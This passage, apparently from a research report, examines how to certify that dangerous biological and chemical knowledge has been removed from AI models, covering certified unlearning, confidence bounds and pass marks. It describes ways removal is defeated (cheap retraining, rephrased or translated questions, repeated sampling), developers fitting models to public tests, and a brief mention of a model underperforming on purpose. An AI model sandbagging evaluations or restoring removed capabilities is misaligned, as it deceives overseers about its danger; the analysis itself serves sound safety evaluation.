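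AI has no equivalent of that curve. The closest evidence from the laboratory trial is that how heavily people used the models did not predict who succeeded at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence "against a simple dose-response relationship". It is weak evidence, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help, and because it concerns how much people used a model rather than how much the model knows. But there is no better evidence for such a relationship. The starting load is also a problem because nothing limits what the next model will know, even though developers can measure what a particular model knows before removal.

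Juice makers must also produce evidence that their process achieves the reduction. When they test it with a harmless substitute for the pathogen, FDA advises using one that is at least as hard to kill. WMDP also uses a harmless substitute, but nobody has established that dangerous knowledge is as easy to remove as the knowledge in its questions. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' check with 122 private questions, which covered one model and one removal method. If several treatments contribute to the 5-log total, each must kill additional organisms, so that a manufacturer does not count the same reduction twice. A developer who adds up the effects of unlearning, refusals and classifiers would need similar evidence that they do not all stop the same attacks.

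AI evaluators could build better validation of this kind, but they would still face an adversary. Microbes can evolve resistance, and the rule expects manufacturers to recheck their processes for it, but nobody tries to revive the dead microbes. People may try to recover what was removed from an open-weight model. Microbes of one strain are also more or less interchangeable, so it does not matter which 99,999 out of 100,000 the process kills. With a weapon, the risk depends heavily on which facts the model retains, and an attacker can look up the missing ones.

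### What percentages are good for

Percentages work well for comparing removal methods on one model. The starting score, the questions and the formula are the same for each method, so a difference in the reductions is evidence of a difference between the methods. Barez and colleagues accept simple scores of this kind as a standard way to measure progress in unlearning, but judge them unsuitable when people rely on unlearning for safety.

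A percentage reduction also indicates which way the risk has moved. A model that has lost knowledge about pathogens is unlikely to have become more useful to someone planning an attack. If the reduction persists after evaluators reformat the questions and retrain the model, they have good reason to think that m has fallen, though they cannot tell by how much. A developer choosing between two filters for the same model could reasonably prefer the one with the larger reduction, provided that it does not leave a more dangerous topic untouched. Such comparisons are also cheap enough to repeat. Chen and colleagues could try several cut-offs for their filter and plot the results, which would be impractical if each cut-off required a $1.9 million laboratory trial.

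## Do mathematical guarantees of unlearning cover dangerous capabilities?

A percentage reduction summarises the results of one test, and another test might have found more of the capability remaining. Certified unlearning instead offers a proof that a model is almost impossible to tell apart from one retrained without certain data. The idea comes from privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to delete their records, and a model trained on those records may have memorised some of them. But the certificate covers the removal of specific data rather than the loss of a capability, so a developer could hold a valid certificate for a model that still gives dangerous help.

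### Nearly the same as retraining

The surest way to make a model forget a record is to delete the record and train again from scratch. This usually costs too much, so certified unlearning asks for a cheaper procedure with nearly the same results. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and two runs rarely produce the same model. The definition therefore compares how likely each procedure is to produce any given result. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, were among the first to define it this way. For every set T of possible models, they require both of the following:

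- P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ
- P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in T) + δ

The parameter ε limits how much more likely any result can be under unlearning than under retraining, or the reverse. At ε = 0 there is no difference, and at ε = 1 the limit is a factor of about 2.7. The parameter δ is roughly the probability that this limit fails, and researchers set it very low, at 1 in 10,000 in Guo and colleagues' experiments. If an inspector starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to have retrained a model or unlearned it, then at ε = 1, ignoring δ, nothing in the model can make the inspector more than 73% sure of either.

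A model can leak private information even when its weights are numerically close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each training example affects only its own weight. Retraining without an example leaves its weight at exactly zero, so even a tiny non-zero weight reveals that the example was once there. A trace of weapons knowledge too faint for anyone to use would hardly matter, so on this point the privacy standard is stricter than safety requires.

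### Deleting an example from a linear model

Guo and colleagues' method works on linear models, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights w* that minimise the total loss over n examples, plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. At w*, the examples and the penalty pull the weights in different directions and balance exactly. Deleting an example upsets the balance by an amount Δ, and a single correction moves the weights to roughly where the new balance lies:

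w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here H describes how sharply the remaining loss curves around w*. If the loss is a squared error, the curvature is the same everywhere and w⁻ is exactly the retrained solution. With other losses, the correction leaves a small error. Guo and colleagues measure this error by the imbalance that remains at w⁻, and prove that it is at most:

4γC² ÷ (λ²(n − 1))

C limits the influence of any one example, and γ limits how quickly the curvature changes. The error shrinks as the dataset grows because each example then has less influence.

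The direction of even a small error can reveal the deleted example, so the method hides the error with noise. The developer has to add this noise during the original training, before anyone asks for a deletion, by including a random term in the loss that shifts the solution slightly. If the shift is large enough compared with the error, an observer can't tell whether an oddity in the weights comes from the deleted example or the noise.

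The amount of noise also limits how much error can build up from successive deletions before the developer has to retrain the model. With noise of standard deviation σ, the limit is σε ÷ c, where c is about 4.4 for a δ of 1 in 10,000. More noise allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate. In a test with 1 million photographs of ten kinds of scene, a model that could absorb over 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. Each deletion took less than 1/250 of the computation needed to retrain.

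The linear model in that test was only the last step. A neural network trained on 1 billion public Instagram images first turned each photograph into a list of features. The certificate did not cover that network because nobody had asked to delete any of its training data. Guo and colleagues also used a language model this way, to supply features for judging film reviews. A language model's knowledge of virology would lie mostly in the part that such a certificate does not cover.

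### How much can a model forget?

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, asked how many training examples a developer can delete before the model gets noticeably worse on new data. They call this number the deletion capacity, and allow the expected loss to be at most 0.01 above the best possible. Their results apply to convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest.

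Sekhari and colleagues' method can be compared with differential privacy, a way of training that limits every example's influence in advance, so the developer need not know which examples people will ask to delete. For n examples and d parameters, differential privacy allows about n ÷ √d deletions. Sekhari and colleagues' method, which uses the examples to be deleted and some stored statistics about the rest, allows about n ÷ d^(1/4). With 1 million examples and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, differential privacy allows 10,000 deletions and their method allows 100,000. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later settled the exact limits for methods based on differential privacy. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) then showed that the number of deletions allowed need not shrink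 as the number of parameters grows.

That last result assumes that the deleted examples resemble the rest of the data, but weapons documents are unusual almost by definition. Unusual examples can take more computation to unlearn, and Guo and colleagues found oddly shaped handwritten digits harder to remove than typical ones.

Sekhari and colleagues also proved that for some problems, no method can delete more than a certain share of the data without harming the model, even with full access to the remaining data. For example, if 500 of 1,000 coin tosses came up heads and 100 of those heads are deleted at their contributors' request, the estimated chance of heads falls from 50% to 44%, although the coin hasn't changed. Deletion capacity counts any loss of accuracy as harm, so it doesn't quite measure what someone removing weapons knowledge needs, since they want the model to get worse at that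 subject.

### Noise in a neural network

The loss of a neural network is not convex. Earlier certificates for non-convex losses required the loss to be smooth, and usually required the developer to be able to calculate how smooth. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) removed these requirements. Its main method first shrinks the model's weights if their overall size exceeds a limit C₀, then trains the model further on the retained data only. At each step, it caps how much the data can change the weights and adds random noise to every weight.

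The proof imagines two such runs, one starting from the original model and the other from a model that never saw the deleted data. The limit C₀ keeps their starting points within a known distance of each other, and the caps stop them from drifting far apart. Each round of noise then makes the two runs harder to distinguish. The variance of the noise needed per step is:

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² ÷ (ε²T)

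T is the number of steps, C₁ is the cap on each correction, and γ here is the step size. Halving ε quadruples the variance of the noise. Once the developer has added enough noise to meet the target, they stop adding it and repair the damage with ordinary training.

Koloskova and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, deleting a random tenth of the training data at ε = 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the noise reduced accuracy almost to zero. With ordinary training, the unlearned model then reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for a model retrained from scratch, and 50% after 23 passes, compared with 30. Both targets are modest, since larger networks exceed 90% on the same photographs. When the team attached a small trainable section to a larger network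 and certified only that section, unlearning was barely faster than retraining on a harder set of photographs, taking 32 passes instead of 34 to reach 60%.

Koloskova and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply to very large models. The method adds separate noise to every weight, so with other settings unchanged, the overall size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. The noise would be about 630 times as large for a model with 8 billion parameters as for their 20,000-parameter classifier, but the limit C₀ on the size of the weights would be the same. Raising C₀ to accommodate a larger model would also increase the noise.

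The loss of accuracy was still a research problem in 2026, when *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) offered a remedy. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, says that most of the theory covers only convex losses and models with few parameters, and that whether most unlearning methods can be certified is poorly understood.

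### A list of documents is not a capability

Better mathematics could solve the problem of scale, but the certificate would still cover only the data the developer listed for deletion. Koloskova and colleagues themselves distinguish removing particular training examples from removing a topic. If a developer finds nine-tenths of the documents on a weapon, a perfect certificate, with ε and δ both zero, guarantees a model equivalent to one trained with the remaining tenth still in its data. Roland and colleagues' filtered model, trained with half the labels missing, would be a poor reference for the same reason.

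A complete list would also be long, and long lists strain the proofs. Guo and colleagues' worst-case error for deleting m examples at once grows with m²:

4γC²m² ÷ (λ²(n − m))

For a single example, the error shrinks as the dataset grows. If m is a fixed share of the data, such as the 8% of documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, the error grows in proportion to the dataset. Training with differential privacy has a similar weakness, because the ε for a group is the ε for one record times the group's size. An ε of 0.01 for one document becomes 10 for 1,000 documents, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000.

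Even with a complete list, the retrained model may still have the capability. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) deleted half of the CIFAR-10 photographs in one category and retrained an image classifier without them. It still labelled about 90% of the deleted photographs correctly, because it had learned the category from the other half. For privacy this is a success, since the deleted photographs had no influence on the retrained network. If recognising that category were the dangerous capability, deleting the photographs would have done very little to remove it. Barez and colleagues raise a similar worry about chemistry, where a model that has lost one way of making a harmful substance may find another that uses different materials.

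The certificate also compares the unlearned model with a retrained model, whether or not the retrained model is safe. Suppose a proportion p of retrained models would fail some test for dangerous capability. The unlearned model then fails with probability at most e^ε × p + δ. If p is 1% and ε is 1, this limit is about 2.7% plus δ, which may be useful. But the definition applies in both directions, so if every retrained model would fail, the unlearned model is guaranteed to fail almost certainly too.

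### Certifying finished weights

A certifier who receives only the finished model cannot check the guarantee, because the definition describes a procedure that could have produced many different models and the certifier has only one of them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can tell from the final weights whether a developer has unlearned anything, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

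Each training step averages the corrections from a small batch of examples, and different batches can give almost identical averages. A developer could therefore edit the record of a training run, replacing every batch that contained a document it claims to have deleted with other documents that produce the same correction. The altered record would lead to the same final model with no sign of the deleted document. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and report that it is feasible with standard models and datasets.

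Asking for the training log doesn't solve the problem, because a forged log can pass inspection. A verifier can rerun the logged steps but has to tolerate small mismatches, since computers can round numbers differently, and a forgery can stay within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can credibly claim only that it ran a particular procedure designed for outside inspection. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a computer ran a given program.

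Finished weights look even less informative in light of *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026), which studies unlearning by someone who has the model and the examples to forget but no other training data. Radić and colleagues proved that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, a toy learner that stores only the largest number it has seen ends with 9 whether it saw 3 and 9 or 8 and 9. After deleting the 9, it should store 3 in the first case and 8 in the second. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and tries to unlearn from it without the original data may face the same difficulty. The paper also finds that a model built for this kind of deletion may have to retain more information about its training data than an ordinary model, which is undesirable if some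 of that data is dangerous.

For data deletion, a certifier would have to supervise the unlearning or receive trustworthy evidence of it, including which documents the developer deleted and how much noise it added. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also argues that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model are generally not auditable. It proposes checking instead whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed. To use this check for weapons knowledge, someone would first have to define that knowledge precisely enough to test for independence.

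Thudi and colleagues' argument is less of a problem for certifying capabilities. Two models with identical weights behave identically, whatever their training data, so a model that can help with a weapon is equally dangerous whether it learned from the listed documents or from others. A certifier can therefore assess the danger by testing the finished model. A forged training history would not change the test results, but the tests can miss dangerous capabilities.

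### Slightly altered photographs

Hsu and colleagues' main purpose was to find out whether unlearned models still recognise near copies of what they should have forgotten. They took each forgotten photograph, changed its pixels by amounts too small to notice, and compared the unlearned model with a retrained one:

residual knowledge = P(unlearned model labels the altered photograph correctly) ÷ P(retrained model labels it correctly)

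A ratio of 1 means the two models do equally well. A ratio above 1 suggests the unlearned model has kept some trace of the photograph. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation of about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten photographs showed residual knowledge.

Some methods that scored well on accuracy still kept traces of the forgotten photographs. NTK, which has its own formal guarantee, nearly matched the retrained model's accuracy, but its ratio stayed above 1 and a standard privacy attack succeeded against it more often. NegGrad+ also came close on accuracy, but it relearned the forgotten photographs in a single pass through the data, while the retrained model needed about 17 on average. Hsu and colleagues propose a further round of training that stops the model from recognising near copies, but they note that guarding against larger alterations weakens the formal guarantee.

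Hsu and colleagues also call such disagreements "inevitable" under certified unlearning, but that word is too strong for what they prove. At ε = 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, the settings that Koloskova and colleagues used, their lower bound on the probability of a disagreement is at most about 3 in 100,000. The proof also assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. The experiments are better evidence, but two networks retrained separately would also disagree on some photographs, and comparing them would show how much of the 7% is ordinary variation. All the networks were small image classifiers, and Hsu and colleagues leave language models as an open problem. For now, the result is a warning that a model can match its reference on the original test items but differ from it on slight variations of them.

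### What a capability certificate could borrow

The theory still specifies two things that most reports of capability removal omit: the model that the unlearned one should resemble and, in advance, how much difference to tolerate. For example, a claim that a method removed 82% of a model's above-chance score includes neither.

An (ε, δ) guarantee would also cover far more than a test score. As Hsu and colleagues point out, it survives any further processing of the model, so the same ε and δ would apply if someone asked questions in a new format, compressed the model or trained it on dangerous documents, provided that they had no copy of the original model. If a model retrained without the dangerous data were expensive to restore, the unlearned one would almost always be expensive to restore too. None of the unlearning experiments described so far gives that assurance. But if the retrained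 model were cheap to restore, the unlearned one would be as well. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered protein model for $47 to $79, and an unlearned model certified to be close to that one would cost a similar amount to restore.

A certifier would therefore have to establish separately that the filtered reference model is safe enough, which requires testing and an agreed level of acceptable capability. A developer that had already trained a filtered model at full size and found it safe could release that model instead. Certified unlearning would be worthwhile only if the developer could judge the reference model without building it, for example by testing smaller filtered models, but the protein results show how much a filter's effect can change with model size.

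## What can a statistical test certify?

A test of a finished model covers only a sample of what it can do. A model that gets 26% of 1,273 questions right might have got 24% or 28% on another set written in the same way. The certifier can set a limit on residual capability before the test, then calculate an upper confidence bound from the result. This bound is roughly the highest true level of capability that could plausibly have produced that result. The model passes only if the bound is below the limit.

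With a one-sided 95% bound, a model whose true level is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If developers submitted only models just over the limit, about one in 20 would pass, and all of those would be over the limit.

### A score of 26%

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set, and estimates the model's accuracy on the whole set. If the model answers a share a of n questions correctly, then:

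- standard error = √(a(1 − a) ÷ n)
- upper bound = a + 1.645 × standard error

Adding 1.645 standard errors to the score gives a one-sided 95% upper bound. For a score of 26% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points and the upper bound is about 28%, so the model could be up to about 3 points above the 25% expected by chance. If the model scored 64% before removal, it was 39 points above chance, and the bound implies that removal cut this above-chance score by at least about 92%, compared with 97% when calculated from the 26% score itself.

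Some developers already publish margins of this kind. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a coding model's WMDP scores as 78.1% on biology, plus or minus 2.3 points, and 64.6% on chemistry, plus or minus 4.5. The chemistry margin is wider mainly because that test has only 408 questions. A score of 26% on it would have an upper bound of nearly 30%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

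A limit too close to chance would fail models that only guess. With 1,273 questions and a limit of 27%, a model that guessed every answer would fail about half the time. With a limit of 30%, the same model would pass more than 99% of the time, but a model with a true accuracy of 28% would still fail slightly more than half the time. Miller recommends doing a power analysis, which means calculating such probabilities before running a test.

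At least one real model, a Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO, has scored 26% on WMDP biology (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025, *Leak@k*). But the model wrote gibberish when asked for free-form answers, and when given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that more than 90% of the time. The upper bound would be correct for this model's score, but we could not tell from it whether the model had lost its knowledge of biology or was broken.

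The formula also assumes the questions are independent. If several questions draw on the same knowledge, a model tends to get them all right or all wrong, so the test provides less information than it would with the same number of independent questions. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error. The same correction would raise the upper bound for a score of 26% on WMDP biology to 32%. A model that guesses would need little correction, because its guesses on related questions are nearly independent. The correction matters most for a model that has kept one topic and lost the others, and a certifier would particularly want to detect such a model.

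### Three hundred failures

Other tests ask whether a model can complete a task, such as producing a working exploit. Suppose it fails in all of n independent trials. If its true success rate were p, it would fail every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 failures and no successes, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures with no successes. A single success in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

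A user who can keep trying is likely to succeed even at a success rate of 1%, since 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same number of attempts gives only a 1% chance. A certifier can run 30,000 trials when a computer does the work and checks the result, but not when people have to do the work. Recruiting 30,000 participants would cost about $370 million at the cost per person of Active Site's laboratory trial. In that trial, four of the 77 people who had models succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 11.5% on their true success rate.

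### How uncertain is the 33% reduction?

Anthropic's data-filtering experiment lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a 33% reduction in the score above chance. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points without saying what it represents. If it is one standard error, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the reduction is approximately:

(5.8 ÷ 8.7) × √((0.4 ÷ 5.8)² + (0.4 ÷ 8.7)²) = 5.5 percentage points

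Here 5.8 and 8.7 are the two scores' distances from chance. The 95% interval for the reduction is 33% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 22% to 44%. If a rule required a reduction of at least 30%, the filter would pass judged by the reported figure but fail judged by the interval's lower bound.

The interval depends on what the 0.4 means. If it is already a 95% margin, the reduction is between about 28% and 39%. But even with all 3,668 WMDP questions, Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for each score, which would widen the interval to 12–54%. The 0.4 may therefore measure uncertainty from something other than the choice of questions.

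A better analysis would compare the two models question by question. Both answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong, so some of the error in their scores should cancel out. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow from 22–44% to about 25–41%. Chen and colleagues could calculate the real figure from the individual answers.

### No significant difference

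A certifier also needs to know whether removal has damaged the model's useful abilities. Chen and colleagues report "no significant drop" on their harmless tests, which means that the drops they saw were small enough to be due to chance, but the true drops could be larger. In an invented example, Miller compares two models on 164 programming questions. One scores 3.1 points lower, with a 95% interval from 7.2 points lower to 1.0 point higher. The difference is not significant, but the model could still be 7 points worse.

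A small or noisy test is more likely to show no significant difference. TOFU's usual pass mark is a result of no significant difference, so using fewer questions would make it easier to pass.

An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is small. The certifier first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. They then test two hypotheses separately, that the altered model is worse by at least the margin and that it is better by at least the margin. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can call the models equivalent within that margin. This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. In Miller's example, that interval runs from about 6.6 points lower to 0.4 points higher, so the models would fail with a margin of 5 points. Developers have a reason to use more questions, since more questions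 narrow the interval and a wide one can't fit inside the margin.

Maiwald and colleagues used this kind of test on their filtered protein models, with a margin of 0.02 nats, where a nat is a unit of prediction loss. A rise of 0.02 nats means the model gives the correct amino acid about 2% less probability on average. On 3,000 non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 nats, and they could reject both a rise and a fall larger than the margin, with p-values below 3 in a trillion. By contrast, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats in the 650-million-parameter model.

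The tiny p-values account only for variation from the choice of proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model once, so their results don't show how much the loss would vary between training runs. Someone also has to judge, before seeing the results, that a 2% fall in probability is harmless. With a margin of 0.005 nats, at least one of the models would have failed.

### All the answers a model might give

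Most unlearning tests record one answer per question, generated by always choosing the most probable token. In ordinary use, models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can produce many different answers. A fact missing from the test answer may appear in one in 20 of these.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed a bound that covers all these possible answers. For each question, they sample many answers, check whether each one reveals the forgotten information, and calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next answer will reveal it. If none of the samples reveals it, their formula is the same as the one for a run of failures. In their TOFU tests, they sampled 1,024 answers per question. If none had revealed the information, the 95% bound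 would be 0.29%.

Sometimes an answer reveals only part of the information. For these cases, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that an answer reveals more than a chosen fraction x:

upper bound = share of sampled answers above x + √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n)

Here α is the accepted chance of error, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. This bound holds for every value of x at once and needs no assumption about how the model's answers are distributed. But with 1,024 answers, the second term adds 3.8 percentage points even if no answer reveals anything. Reducing that term to 0.01 percentage points would take about 150 million answers, so the yes-or-no version is far better for certifying that leaks are rare.

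Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its most likely answers suggested the unlearning had worked, but when they sampled more answers, some contained the forgotten facts. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. An upper bound also depends on the sample size, so the model may have leaked less often than that on those questions. With 28 answers or fewer, the bound would be above 10% even if none of them leaked.

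Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this approach measures leakage one answer at a time, while an attacker can ask repeatedly and needs only one useful answer. For a single question, if the chance of a leak is at most p per answer, the chance of at least one leak in k independent answers is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Even the 0.29% bound from 1,024 clean answers rises to 31% over 128 answers, so a certifier has to decide how many attempts the certificate should cover.

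Reisizadeh and colleagues measured this directly on TOFU, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives the chance, averaged over questions, that at least one answer revealed the fact.

| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with Scholten and colleagues' added penalty | 24.6% | 76.4% |
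| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model was never trained on the facts, so its successes must be guesses or errors in the automated marking. A limit of 50% over 128 answers would fail this model, so a certifier needs a filtered reference model here too. Scholten and colleagues' penalty makes a model's answers on forgotten subjects less varied, but it did not help in this comparison. RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues introduce, did far better than the rest. However, it works by finding leaking answers to the forget questions and training the model against them, so its low score is weaker evidence about questions not used in that training.

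### Beyond the questions in the test

A confidence bound applies only to questions like those in the test. WMDP is not a random sample of dangerous questions, and it leaves out the most sensitive material, so a bound from WMDP covers only other questions that the same process might have produced. A certifier could also use the 122 questions that Li and colleagues kept private, but with so few questions, a score of 26% would have an upper bound of about 33%.

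The bound also depends on how the evaluator asks the questions. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), a Zephyr model unlearned with RMU scored 14.6% on WMDP biology, and 29.3% after the researchers translated the questions into another language. For a test with 1,273 questions, the upper bound on the first score would be about 16%, far below 29.3%. The first score was low partly because the model failed to answer some questions. When it did answer, it was right 39% of the time, well above chance, so a certifier should decide before the test how to score missing answers.

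Similarly, a bound for a chatbot may not hold when the same model works as an agent, a program that can search databases and use other software. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) planted invented personal details in an agent's weights, prompt or database, then checked its answers, reasoning, tool use and other outputs. In one case, a filter removed a date of birth from the agent's answer but left it in the results of a database search. When the details were in the prompt or the database, the agent leaked them on 22% to 86% of queries. The standard benchmarks would report no leakage, because they test only what is in the weights. These were private facts, and changing a model's weights can't erase a database. But a weapons certificate would have the same gap if it covered only the model's final answers and the developer then gave the model a search tool.

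Attackers create a harder problem because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 ways of asking for help never work and one always does. The average success rate is 0.1%, and a certifier who tries 300 at random has a 74% chance of seeing no success. The resulting upper bound of 1% would be correct for the average success rate, but anyone who found the prompt that works would succeed every time. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover only fixed inputs. A certifier can hire skilled attackers to look for prompts that work, but if they find none, the certifier can't use that result to calculate a limit on what other attackers could find.

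Bounding the leak rate separately for each question prevents a good average from hiding a bad result on one question, but it takes more samples. To be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 1% on all 1,273 biology questions at once, a certifier would need about 1,010 clean answers to each, or nearly 1.3 million in total.

### Testing until the model passes

Anyone can download WMDP, so a developer can train a model to fail its questions without removing the knowledge behind them. Li and colleagues designed their unlearning method to work without the questions so that it would remove the whole subject. A developer can also fit a model to the test unintentionally, by trying many settings and keeping the one with the lowest score. Either way, the questions are no longer a fair sample for that model, so the confidence bound is invalid.

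The certifier could instead use questions that the developer has never seen. Matching the precision of WMDP biology would take more than 1,000 questions. They would also become less useful with each test, because the developer could use the score to adjust the next version. The certifier could slow this by reporting only a pass or a fail, and by keeping some questions for a final test.

Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A developer might not even need to change the model between attempts. The paper *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these statistics, points out that a model that samples its answers can score noticeably differently on the same test.

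Preregistration addresses this by making the certifier write down the questions, scoring rules, limit, and number of permitted attempts before testing starts. For ten attempts, the simplest adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten, so each attempt needs 99.5% confidence. The upper bound on a score of 26% then rises from 28.0% to 29.2%, and bounding a success rate at 1% takes about 530 failures instead of 300.

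Yu and colleagues fixed their statistical tests in advance and used a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among all positive results. That suits a comparison of many unlearning methods, where a few errors do little harm, but a certifier deciding whether to release one dangerous model needs to limit the chance of any false pass.

A certifier doesn't need to correct for multiple testing if the model must pass every test, such as the same questions in six formats. A model that is over the limit in any format has at most a 5% chance of passing in that format, so it has no greater chance of passing in all six. The certifier does need to correct when one pass among several attempts is enough, and the correction works only if the certifier knows about every attempt. If the questions are public, a developer can run the test privately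 any number of times and submit only the version that passed.

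## Which residual levels could count as acceptable?

A confidence bound can show that a model is probably below a limit, but someone still has to choose the limit. Researchers and developers have used or suggested at least five kinds: chance-level performance, parity with a filtered reference model, no more capability than public models have, no meaningful uplift over the internet, and recovery that takes more than a stated amount of resources. The first two come from research on removal methods. Developers deciding whether to release a model have mostly compared it with public models or with the internet.

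### Five possible pass marks

Under a chance-level rule, a model passes if the upper bound on its score is close to the score from guessing, for example below 28% on a four-option test. The test takes few resources and requires no second model for comparison. Removal researchers often aim for chance-level scores, but whether a model stays at that level can depend on the question format. When O'Brien and colleagues interfered directly with their filtered models' activations, the attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on the same questions without answer options. They suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. A chance-level rule would also fail a model that had kept only harmless textbook virology, and pass one that retained all its capability but underperformed on purpose.

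Parity requires the model to be about as capable as one that never saw the dangerous data. For weapons knowledge, only an upper limit matters:

model's score − filtered reference model's score < d

Here d is a margin that the certifier sets in advance. TOFU's statistical test and certified unlearning both use versions of this rule. The certifier would have to repeat the comparison after retraining both models, because a model can match the reference's answers and still relearn the subject much faster than the reference does. The main weakness is that the reference model may itself be dangerous, and training one at full size costs about as much as training the original model.

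A developer can instead require that a new model be no more capable than the best public model. The reasoning is that an attacker gains little from a model if an equally good one is free to download. The comparison is fairly easy to make, since evaluators can give both models the same questions. Reflection did this when it tested Beam against Kimi K3, and OpenAI did it before releasing its gpt-oss models. But the public models may already be dangerous, and the limit rises whenever someone publishes a better one.

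An uplift rule limits m − b, the difference between a person's chance of success with the model and with the internet alone. Of the five rules, it comes closest to limiting the harm people worry about. The lowest level for weapons in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that offer "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, or minor uplift to experts. OpenAI's examples for that level include troubleshooting common failures without prompting and giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. That is a generous reading of "minimal", given that wrong advice about a single choice stopped many of the novices in Active Site's trial. Measuring uplift properly requires a trial of that kind, and even a large trial can have a wide margin of error.

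A recovery budget sets the highest acceptable score for a model after an attacker has used a stated amount of resources to restore the capability. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models up to a stated amount of retraining, and Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Neither team proposed its figure as a general pass mark.

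The recovery cost may also fall on only one person. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. If someone restores a dangerous capability and publishes the model, everyone else only has to download it. A budget would therefore have to be based on the best-funded person likely to share a restored model, rather than a typical attacker. It would also have to allow for cheaper computing and better methods while copies remain in circulation.

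### The levels developers use now

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks often set capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The assistance is measured against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

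A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It is also Critical if, when connected to equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

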